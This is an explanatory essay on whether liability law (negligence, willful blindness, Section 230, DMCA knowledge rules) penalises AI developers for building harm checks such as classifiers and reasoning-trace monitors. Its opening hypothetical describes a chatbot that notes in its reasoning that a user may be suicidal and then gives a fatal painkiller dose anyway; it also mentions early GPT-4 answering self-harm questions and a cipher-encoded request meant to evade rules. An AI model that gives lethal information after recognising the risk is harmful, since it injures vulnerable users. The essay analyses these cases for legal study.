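# Does liability law discourage AI developers from building models that check for harm?

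## Harm checks in AI systems and what the law asks about knowledge

A harm check is any step in which an AI system, or a monitor attached to it, assesses whether an output or action would cause harm, before or while it happens. The large AI developers build such checks into their chatbots and agents, and the checks leave records. Liability law decides who pays for an injury, and the decision sometimes depends on what the defendant knew, so a record of a danger spotted in advance can help an injured person win in court. A system that never checks leaves no such record. People dispute whether this gives developers a reason to build systems that don't check, because ordinary negligence law (liability for failing to take reasonable care) also holds companies liable for not looking for dangers.

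Suppose two companies each run a chatbot. After an hour of messages about a breakup and sleepless nights, a user of each chatbot asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, and each chatbot gives the figure. In its reasoning trace (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action, also called chain of thought), the first chatbot writes that the user may be at risk of self-harm, and then that any pharmacology textbook has the number. The second chatbot does not check for harm at all. Both users take the dose, survive with liver damage, and sue.

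In a lawsuit against the first company, the plaintiff will ask for the trace during discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and records. A jury may then read a sentence, written seconds before the answer, that names the danger. The second company has no such record to hand over, but its lawyers will have to explain why it sold the public a chatbot with no way to detect suicidal users when its competitors had several. Which company is in the worse position depends on the legal standard that governs the claim, and on whether a sentence that no employee ever read counts as something the company knew.

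### Where knowledge of harm comes from

A developer can learn of a danger at four points, and the earliest is testing before release. Developers "red-team" their models, which means that people try to make a model produce something harmful and then look for a fix. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) repeats some of what OpenAI's safety team found in early versions of GPT-4, which readily answered a question about how to cut oneself without others noticing and another about how to launder money undetected. Testing produces reports, and the company often publishes part of them. When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it published a report on its safety evaluations and on red-teaming by outsiders. Such reports can prove that a company knew, perhaps months before an injury, that its model could fail in a certain way, but they contain nothing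 about any particular user.

Once the model is in use, a classifier may monitor conversations. This is a separate program, usually much smaller than the chatbot, that scores each message for how likely it is to belong to a category such as violence or self-harm. A score above some threshold produces a flag, a recorded signal that something may be dangerous. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage terms for its consumer products. When a user deletes a conversation, the company removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the conversation as a violation of the usage policy, however, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The company may therefore keep records of deleted conversations longest when a check has flagged them, and it can still hold a score five years after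 the text is gone.

The model's own reasoning trace is a richer record, because it contains reasons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a sample that shows what a plaintiff might find in one. A user asked, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a pornography site that the police could not trace. In the trace, the model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to get around the rules, goes through the relevant policy and concludes that the content is disallowed. It then refuses. If the model had answered, the trace would have recorded in plain English what the danger was and which of the company's own rules the answer broke.

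Finally, people carry out some harm checks. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in the context of surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Each review produces a decision by an employee, which is an ordinary form of corporate knowledge. One pending lawsuit relies heavily on such a decision. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports the complaint's allegations that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed and restored it a day later. The plaintiff, whom the man was allegedly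 stalking, says the company knew he was dangerous. These are only allegations, but the plaintiff could not make them if OpenAI had neither flagged the account nor had staff review it.

Testing gives a developer general knowledge, such as that its model sometimes helps people who are planning to hurt themselves. A score, a trace or a reviewer's note about one user's conversation can give it specific knowledge. The distinction matters because a negligence claim can usually rest on general knowledge. The law typically excuses defendants from liability for unforeseeable injuries, and nobody can predict which dangerous answer a language model will give to a question it has never seen. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Lior's reply that courts can ask whether failures are foreseeable as a class, even when single instances are not. The paper accepts that this helps to establish a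 duty of care, but holds that it leaves open how to divide the fault between a developer and a user who both contributed to the harm.

General knowledge is also very hard to avoid. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that developers themselves acknowledge that people may seriously misuse their models, which will tend to make such misuse foreseeable in court. Leaving out a harm check does not change this. The check adds specific knowledge, and some legal rules apply only to those who have it.

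### How developers build the checks

The reasoning trace became a legal issue only recently, because of a change in how developers train models to avoid harm. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI. A model answered a harmful request, was instructed to criticize its answer against a written principle, and then rewrote the answer. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose between pairs of answers using similar principles, and Anthropic used its choices for further training.

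All of that criticism happens in training. As OpenAI stresses when contrasting it with its own method, Constitutional AI uses the written principles only to produce training labels, and the finished model does not explicitly reason about them when it responds to a user. So a chatbot of the 2022 type may behave carefully and still leave no written deliberation about any given conversation. This makes the contrast between the two companies in the example slightly less clear, because a model can be safer without leaving more evidence.

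Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about safety during the conversation. The company first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model the relevant part of its safety policy with each practice prompt, collected reasoning traces and answers that referred to the policy, and deleted the policy text from the examples. A model trained on these examples learns to recall the policy unprompted and reason from it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policy graded the results. By OpenAI's measurements, the o1 model trained this way gave in to fewer malicious prompts and refused fewer harmless ones than its rivals. This matters to litigators because the training rewards good use of the trace, so the trace for a risky request will normally discuss the risk.

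*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes several other projects that use this approach, with one model writing the policy-based reasoning and a different model learning from it. Developers also now use reasoning models as monitors. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists them alongside classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material). These monitors make the distinction between classifiers and reasoning traces less clear, because they can produce written reasons about a conversation between other parties.

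The checks also cover longer periods than they used to. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates meant to catch risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI reasons that a single message may look harmless when a pattern across one long conversation, or several, does not. That is surely right for safety, but looking for these patterns also means that the system assembles something closer to a case history of a single person, which is a very specific kind of knowledge.

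### The ladder of fault

Injury law has a hierarchy of fault, in which injuring someone on purpose is worse, other things equal, than causing the same injury through carelessness (Simons and Cardi, 2017). At higher levels of fault, the plaintiff has to prove more about the defendant's state of mind, and a court can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation.

| Standard | What the injured person must prove | What the trace changes in the example |
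|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company's product or activity caused the injury; its care and knowledge are irrelevant | Nothing |
| Negligence | The company failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken | It can help either side |
| Recklessness | The company knew of a substantial and unjustified risk and went ahead | It may help to prove awareness |
| Knowledge | The company actually knew the fact that makes its conduct wrongful, such as that this user was in danger | It may be the whole case, if it counts as the company's knowledge |
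| Intent | The company meant to cause the injury, or was practically certain that it would follow | Little, since "may be at risk" is far from certainty |

It isn't settled which standard of liability courts will mostly apply to AI developers. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the law carry great weight in American courts, began its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project in 2024, after the first cases had reached the courts. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, and van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that frontier AI development could qualify, though courts rarely add new activities to this category. When a court treats a chatbot as a product, they say, the law is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others, and it varies from state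 to state.

The second company is in trouble under negligence, which is the default rule. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that a court asks whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected, and whether it would have prevented the harm. Its example is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. A farmer built a haystack at the edge of his land, and when his neighbor repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned the neighbor's cottages. The court compared his conduct with that of a prudent person, regardless of whether he had done his honest best. The law may likewise hold a company to constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that it should have had, whether or not it did. Courts also treat a departure from industry safety practice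 as strong evidence of negligence, so the second company's position gets worse as more competitors install checks.

The first company could also be liable for negligence. Its check produced a warning, but the company did not act on it, so a plaintiff will argue that it had already paid for the precaution and failed to use it. But a record of checking can also help the defense. In the case over the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on his chat history to argue that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

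The order reverses under a knowledge rule, which makes liability depend on what the defendant actually knew. Showing that the second company should have looked does not help the plaintiff under such a rule. The first company has the trace, and its best remaining argument is that a model's text is not the company's knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects that argument for any risk explicitly identified in a system's logs.

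### Willful blindness

Courts have long recognized that liability rules that depend on knowledge encourage people to avoid learning the facts. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people who believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. The leading modern statement of the doctrine is in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in a foreign market, where it carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no problem. The Court could see no motive for withholding this information except to "manufacture a claim of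 plausible deniability".

The Court held, eight to one, that willful blindness was equivalent to knowledge if the defendant personally believed the fact was very likely true and took deliberate action to avoid finding out. To keep the test narrow, the Court rejected the lower court's version, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, and placed willful blindness above both recklessness and negligence. Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine in a civil patent case. State courts hearing injury claims against AI companies need not adopt the same wording.

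If they did, the second company would have a decent chance of escaping liability. It no doubt believes that some of its users are suicidal. But ChatGPT alone handles hundreds of millions of interactions, so the probability that any given user is in danger is low, and a company that has never checked can honestly deny having believed that a particular user was. It is also not obvious that never building a classifier is a deliberate action. A company that built one, disliked what it found, and then switched it off or told its engineers to stop storing traces would look much more like Pentalpha. A company with a memo in its files recommending against a check on legal grounds might too.

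There is probably a gap, then, between the carelessness that negligence law punishes and the active avoidance of knowledge that *Global-Tech* requires, and a developer that never checks for harm may fall into it. How much the gap matters depends on how often the developer's knowledge is an element of the claim, and on both the injuries a check prevents and the evidence it creates. Two questions remain: when does adding a check to the same system raise the developer's legal exposure after counting both effects, and does that change what developers build?

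## Stratton Oakmont and the making of Section 230

The idea that a business may be legally safer if it doesn't look at what it distributes is much older than AI. In the 1950s, a Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for booksellers to keep an obscene book in their shops, whether or not they knew what was in it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Smith v. California* (1959). Justice Brennan reasoned that booksellers who could be jailed for any book on their shelves would stock only those they had inspected, so the public would lose access to many lawful books. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that a bookseller had some knowledge of a book's contents. The Court didn't decide how much knowledge was required, but it noted that prosecutors could use circumstantial evidence and didn't need a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the book.

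The law of defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation) made a similar distinction. A newspaper that prints a defamatory statement is liable as if it had written it. A bookshop, library or newsstand, which lawyers call a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statement. When people began posting messages on commercial computer networks, judges had to decide whether the networks were more like newspapers or distributors.

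A federal court in New York gave the first answer in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). A newsletter on CompuServe's journalism forum had carried allegedly defamatory statements about a competitor of the newsletter. CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before its publisher uploaded it, and the court compared the company to a library. CompuServe won without a trial because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

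### What the court held against Prodigy

Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board wrote that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, had committed fraud in a stock offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher.

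Ain gave two reasons for treating Prodigy differently from CompuServe. Prodigy had told the public that it controlled what appeared on its boards, and one of its directors had likened it to a responsible newspaper. It also exercised that control, using software to screen every posting for offensive language and "Board Leaders" to enforce written guidelines, with an "emergency delete function" for removing messages. In the opinion, which the online newsletter Computer underground Digest (1995) reprinted a week later, Prodigy protested that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. Ain replied that Prodigy still had control over its boards, even if that control was incomplete.

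Because Prodigy screened posts, the court treated it as a publisher, and the plaintiff did not have to show that anyone at the company had read or known about the posts about Stratton Oakmont. Ain contrasted Prodigy with local television stations that had broadcast a disputed CBS report. The stations had a contractual right to censor the program, three hours in which to do it, and a history of occasionally censoring other programs, but another court had still declined to treat them as publishers. Prodigy's Board Leaders spent time monitoring and deleting posts, and Ain apparently gave more weight to using the power to censor than to having it.

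CompuServe had hired an outside firm to edit its forum and won, which suggested that a company might get around this by outsourcing. Prodigy's contract likewise said that Board Leaders were not its agents, but Ain held that the leader of "Money Talk" was its agent because of how much direction Prodigy gave Board Leaders.

The decision did not make Prodigy pay anything. It opened the way for a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care, MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that June. But it created what people now call the moderator's dilemma. A service can check content and risk a publisher's liability for whatever it misses, or not check and keep the lighter liability of a distributor. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Prodigy's daily messages was defamatory. If Prodigy didn't screen, six libels a day would appear, and it would be liable only for those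 it knew or had reason to know about. If it screened and caught five of the six, it could be liable for the remaining one as though it were the author.

Ain had anticipated the objection that networks would stop moderating. He thought families who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the added legal exposure. That might be true of some services, but customers would have to pay for the whole benefit of moderation, including the benefit to people who would otherwise be libeled on a bulletin board, who often aren't customers.

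### The two halves of Section 230

Congress rejected Ain's ruling within nine months. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. On the House floor in August 1995, Cox described the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings, called their result backward, and said Congress should encourage such companies to do everything possible to help parents control what reached their children. The conference report on the final bill listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

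Section 230(c)(1) does this by forbidding the classification that Ain had used. Nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider", so screening can no longer make a service liable as the publisher of its users' posts. The statute defines a content provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A service that helps write a post can therefore lose this protection for that post.

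Section 230(c)(2) protects the act of moderation. A service faces no civil liability for restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". If Prodigy deletes a rude message, its author can't win damages for the deletion. Neither provision obliges anyone to check anything. Cox and Wyden expected that services would moderate once doing so carried no legal penalty. (Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, for which Congress later set up a separate system of notices.)

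### Zeran and liability after notice

The statute used the word "publisher" and did not mention distributors. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a service was still liable for a libel it knew about, just as a bookshop would be. Kenneth Zeran made this argument against America Online (AOL). Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, a prankster posted a message on AOL advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and telling buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL the same day and repeatedly afterwards, but new messages kept appearing. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

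Zeran lost. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230(c)(1) protects both. He reasoned that once a service receives a complaint, it has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message, as a publisher does. He also thought that liability after notice would lead services to remove whatever anyone complained about, because they could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down. And a service that investigated and screened its own boards would receive notice of more problems, which would "create a stronger basis for liability", so it would probably give up screening.

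This last argument is a closer precedent for the worry about harm checks than *Stratton Oakmont* is. Ain had penalized screening because it made Prodigy look like an editor. Wilkinson argued that whenever liability depends on knowledge, those who look for problems will find them and then be liable for them.

The drawback of Wilkinson's solution is that AOL would have been equally immune if its staff had listened to Zeran and done nothing. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* calls the decision wrong and considers it ironic that he found a broad free-speech purpose in a law that Congress had designed to encourage screening. Florida's highest court followed *Zeran* by four votes to three in *Doe v. AOL* (2001). A mother had alleged that a man used AOL's chat rooms to market sexual recordings of her eleven-year-old son, and that AOL received complaints about him but didn't suspend his account. The dissenters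 thought it absurd that a law meant to reward efforts to clean up the internet should protect a company that allegedly knew about the problem and made no effort to fix it.

Defenders of the rule reply that a complaint is not proof. In the Prodigy case, for example, Porush later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so deleting the posts when his firm objected would have suppressed a warning that investors could have used. Defenders also say that Section 230 leaves the original author liable, although that was little help to Zeran, who sued two companies but never the anonymous prankster.

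*Zeran* removes the legal penalties both for checking and for failing to check, so how much a service moderates depends on its advertisers, its users and the people who run it.

### Does safety training forfeit immunity?

Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, but a chatbot composes its answers. According to Henderson and colleagues, whether a chatbot has immunity may depend on how developers built it, and some safer designs may be less likely to qualify.

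The case for immunity is strongest for a system that only quotes existing web pages. Such a system resembles a search engine, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) another appeals court held Google immune for the snippets that accompany its search results. The case is weaker for a system that retrieves pages and paraphrases them, since it can add statements that none of the pages contain. It is weaker still for a language model that retrieves nothing and writes new text from patterns in its training data.

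Training a model on human feedback complicates this. If a developer relies on ratings from its users, it can argue that the material still comes from third parties, but users can also corrupt the model, as they did with Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. If the developer instead pays contractors to write good answers as training data, it gets a safer model but looks more like the author of the output. Henderson and colleagues conclude that companies that "put their head in the sand may be immune", while those that intervene may lose their immunity, and suggest that "we may now be back where we started", with *Stratton Oakmont*. For example, a system that repeats a stranger's encouragement of suicide word for word might be protected, while a model tuned to avoid such text might not be when the tuning fails.

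This incentive is hard to exploit in practice, though. Quoting more makes a copyright defense harder and doesn't guarantee immunity. Henderson and colleagues mention a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system caused the danger by leaving out the heading, and a court might well hold the company responsible for that.

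Henderson and colleagues also propose a solution under existing law, which is to read (c)(2) broadly so that a good-faith effort to remove false speech does not make a developer liable when it otherwise would not be. But (c)(2) refers to restricting access to material, and people injured by a chatbot usually sue over what it told them. Henderson and colleagues themselves expect courts to stop short of extending it to every generative model.

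A more basic objection is that developers never had this immunity to lose. Cox, the statute's co-author, has said that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense," as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), when he said that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting other people's content. AI companies might answer that a chatbot merely remixes its training data, and the legal scholar Jess Miers has argued that Section 230 should protect such systems. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false statement had never existed before. The law professor Eugene Volokh adds that if developers were immune, the victim of a libel that nobody else wrote would have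 no one to sue.

This objection seems right for most chatbots. Henderson and colleagues concede much of it, since they also think a plain generative model is unlikely to qualify for immunity in many cases. In the example of the two chatbots asked about a fatal dose, each composed its own answer, so probably neither company has immunity, and the first lost none by adding a harm check. The forfeiture argument still matters for products that mostly quote or summarize.

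Checking a model's words is also different from shaping them, because a classifier that blocks a message contributes nothing to its content. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a website does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content. The same court has been much less receptive to a Section 230 defense when AI helps write the content. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), victims of a stock scam sued over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta offered advertisers AI enhancements. Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that the judge fairly easily found that such help could count as taking part in what made the ads illegal.

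Another part of *Bouck* bears more directly on harm checks. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought even a cursory look at the ad would have raised suspicion of fraud. Meta responded that software, not a person, had reviewed it. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to review ads that way. The plaintiffs lost anyway, and this is one trial judge's opinion, but it suggests that a company can't count on automated review to excuse it for missing what a person would have noticed.

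A developer without immunity can still avoid liability under ordinary rules of fault, and safety work can help it do so. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company over a false statement by ChatGPT. According to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent.

### Anderson v. TikTok and the law in late 2026

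The moderator's dilemma may be returning for social media. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok's algorithm put a video of it in her feed. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed her mother's lawsuit to proceed. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, which had described a platform's curation of other people's posts as expression that the First Amendment protects. The judges reasoned that if curation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for what others say. Judge Matey wrote separately and, as TeachPrivacy notes, would have gone further by letting plaintiffs sue over the knowing distribution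 of harmful videos, which is roughly the liability that *Zeran* had abolished.

*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) criticizes the ruling. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports the result but doubts the judges' reasoning. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* (Huddleston) warns of a new moderator's dilemma. A service that demotes dangerous videos is also curating, and under *Anderson* it could become liable for the selection that remains.

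Several other courts have rejected *Anderson*'s approach or reached the opposite result. In *M.P. v. Meta*, discussed in Walker (2026), the Fourth Circuit held Meta immune from claims that it steered the man who committed the 2015 Charleston massacre toward white supremacist content. A New York appeals court also ruled for the platforms in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case about the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) quotes the court's warning that the contrary rule would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it". The case then went to New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief on July 31, according to its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* notes that the *Moody*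 majority never addressed Section 230, and that the justices had earlier declined to decide whether the law covered Google's recommendations of ISIS videos.

A more technical ruling may matter as much for companies that keep records of their checks. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) also criticizes the ruling, arguing that early dismissal was the law's main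 benefit. Discovery comes before trial, so a company with a good Section 230 defense may now have to hand over its flags and reviewers' notes before an appeals court considers that defense.

Texas tried to require checking with a law that made platforms monitor and filter content, but a federal appeals court blocked its enforcement in July 2026. In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, Calvert (2026) worries about a dissent by Judge James Ho that would weaken Section 230. In August 2026, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general pursue claims that the company had designed its services to addict young users, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

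Congress has done less than the courts to narrow Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023, but that Congress ended without passing it. Henderson and colleagues observe that the bill's existence suggests AI might otherwise have immunity. In August 2026, Techdirt contrasted all the talk in Congress of reforming or repealing Section 230 with how courts had steadily narrowed it over three or four years.

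### Where the comparison with Prodigy breaks down

Prodigy could have avoided being treated as a publisher by dismissing its Board Leaders, switching off its screening software and no longer advertising its standards. It would then have looked like CompuServe, which passed on what other people wrote. An AI developer cannot do the same, because its model would still write the answers even if the developer removed the safety training and every monitor.

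A court in Munich treated the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Techdirt reports that the overviews had falsely tied two publishers to scams and shady business practices, connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. German courts do not apply Section 230, but American judges will face the same facts about who wrote the text.

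A chatbot developer is therefore unlikely to lose a distributor's protection by screening, as Prodigy did. Wilkinson's concern in *Zeran* is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the words. Under any rule that requires knowledge for liability, a developer can acquire that knowledge by running a harm check.

The older problem could persist where a company only passes on someone else's output. Henderson and colleagues think that a service hosting only other developers' models, as Hugging Face's chat product did, probably has immunity even if the models' creators do not. Such a host could lose that immunity by rewriting the answers to make them safer.

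## Knowledge standards in copyright law and European platform law

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so Congress had to decide separately what duties website operators have to copyright owners when users upload songs and films without permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives operators a safe harbor, a rule that protects a defendant from liability if it meets stated conditions. Some of the conditions depend on what the operator knows, so courts have spent more than 25 years working out when a company knows about something on its own servers, and whether it takes on more liability by looking.

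### The conditions of section 512(c)

Section 512(c) of the DMCA protects companies that store material for their users. To qualify, a host must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances" and must not interfere with the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works. It must also meet conditions about knowledge, control and notice.

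The host must not actually know that the material infringes copyright or be aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. If it gains either kind of knowledge, it keeps its protection by removing the material "expeditiously". It loses protection if it earns money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A copyright owner can also send a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy, and the host must then promptly take the copy down.

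Suppose a user uploads a pirated film to a video site. If nobody at the site has looked at it, the safe harbor protects the site until the studio sends a notice. If an employee watches it and the piracy is obvious, the site has to remove it without waiting for a notice, or it can lose the safe harbor for that film. Damages for willful infringement run up to $150,000 per work.

Section 512(m) adds that a host's protection does not depend on "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". A host can therefore choose not to monitor without losing the safe harbor, but the provision does not guarantee that monitoring will leave it no worse off. A federal appeals court has paraphrased the provision as though monitoring could never lead to liability. That rule would be useful, but it goes further than the statute's text.

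### General and specific knowledge

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube knew that users were uploading television shows, but in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this general awareness wasn't enough to establish actual or red-flag knowledge. A host has actual knowledge if it knew of a specific infringement, and red-flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court reasoned that a host can't remove something promptly unless it knows which item to remove.

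Checking for infringing clips hurt YouTube's legal position for a time. In 2006 Jawed Karim, one of its founders, wrote a report that listed well-known shows whose clips were still on the site and suggested removing blatantly illegal material before anyone complained. That report became some of the best evidence against the company. The Second Circuit held that a jury could infer specific knowledge from documents like it, and set aside YouTube's earlier victory. YouTube won again in 2013 because Viacom could not show which of the clips in the lawsuit anyone at YouTube had known about.

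The Ninth Circuit adopted the same rule in *UMG v. Shelter Capital* (2013), a case about the video site Veoh. Hosting music videos while knowing that some users might share infringing ones did not give Veoh actual knowledge of infringement. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright Affirmative Defense*, a model jury instruction, a warning from someone who doesn't own the copyright does not give a host actual knowledge either. Veoh had used filtering software and still kept the safe harbor.

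A leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, argues that both courts misread the red-flag clause. It reasons that general awareness can be enough because the red-flag clause refers only to "infringing activity", while the clause on actual knowledge refers to "the material". On this reading, a chief executive who had read a news article calling the site a den of piracy might have to face a jury. But to act on that general awareness, the host would have to search the whole site, which section 512(m) is supposed to make unnecessary, and it would never know whether it had removed enough.

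Under both rulings, willful blindness can still count as knowledge, but section 512(m) narrows the doctrine. When the Second Circuit first heard *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*, in 2016, it refused to require hosts to investigate whenever their employees had grounds for suspicion. A host may lose protection by ignoring an obvious infringement, but not by failing to investigate a mere suspicion. Copyright law therefore gives considerable protection to companies that don't look for infringement.

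### Moderators, employees and matching software

LiveJournal, a social media company, faced legal trouble because it reviewed posts before they appeared. Its most popular forum, "Oh No They Didn't!", covered celebrity gossip. Users submitted posts, and moderators published about a third of them after checking for newsworthiness, copyright infringement, pornography and harassment. Most moderators were volunteers, but LiveJournal had hired one to lead the forum so that it could grow the site and sell advertising. Mavrix, a photography company, sued over twenty photographs posted there. It had never sent LiveJournal a takedown notice, and LiveJournal removed the posts once it was sued.

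The trial court ruled for LiveJournal, but in *Mavrix Photographs, LLC v. Live Journal, Inc* (2017) the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for trial. Section 512(c) covers only material stored "at the direction of a user". If the moderators were LiveJournal's agents, as Prodigy's Board Leader was in *Stratton Oakmont*, a jury might find that LiveJournal itself had published the photographs. The moderators' knowledge could also count as the company's. LiveJournal had no technical way to tell which moderator had approved a post, and its paid leader didn't remember approving these. The court told the trial judge to reconsider whether Mavrix should be allowed to find out who the moderators were. If an automated check had approved the posts and logged its decisions, Mavrix would have needed to find out much less.

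Reviewing posts clearly made LiveJournal worse off, since a site where the same users posted directly would have had a much easier defense. Rosenfeld, Kumar and Herd (2017) told their law firm's clients about the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Holds Website Can Lose DMCA Safe Harbor by Using Moderators*. The Disruptive Competition Project's *The Ninth Circuit’s Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal* objects that the court's hostility to substantive review contradicts what Congress wanted. But the ruling is narrower than these titles suggest. The court accepted that a host can do some manual screening for infringement or pornography and keep the safe harbor. It was more troubled by moderators choosing posts that would interest readers, which has little to do with checking for harm.

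The video site Vimeo let users post videos without prior review, and its staff looked at some of them afterwards. Record companies sued in 2009. In 2013 the trial court dismissed many of the claims where the plaintiffs had no evidence that employees had seen the videos. Claims about videos that employees had liked, commented on or promoted continued for another twelve years. By the end, 281 videos were in dispute, and the plaintiffs had chosen all of them because an employee had interacted with them.

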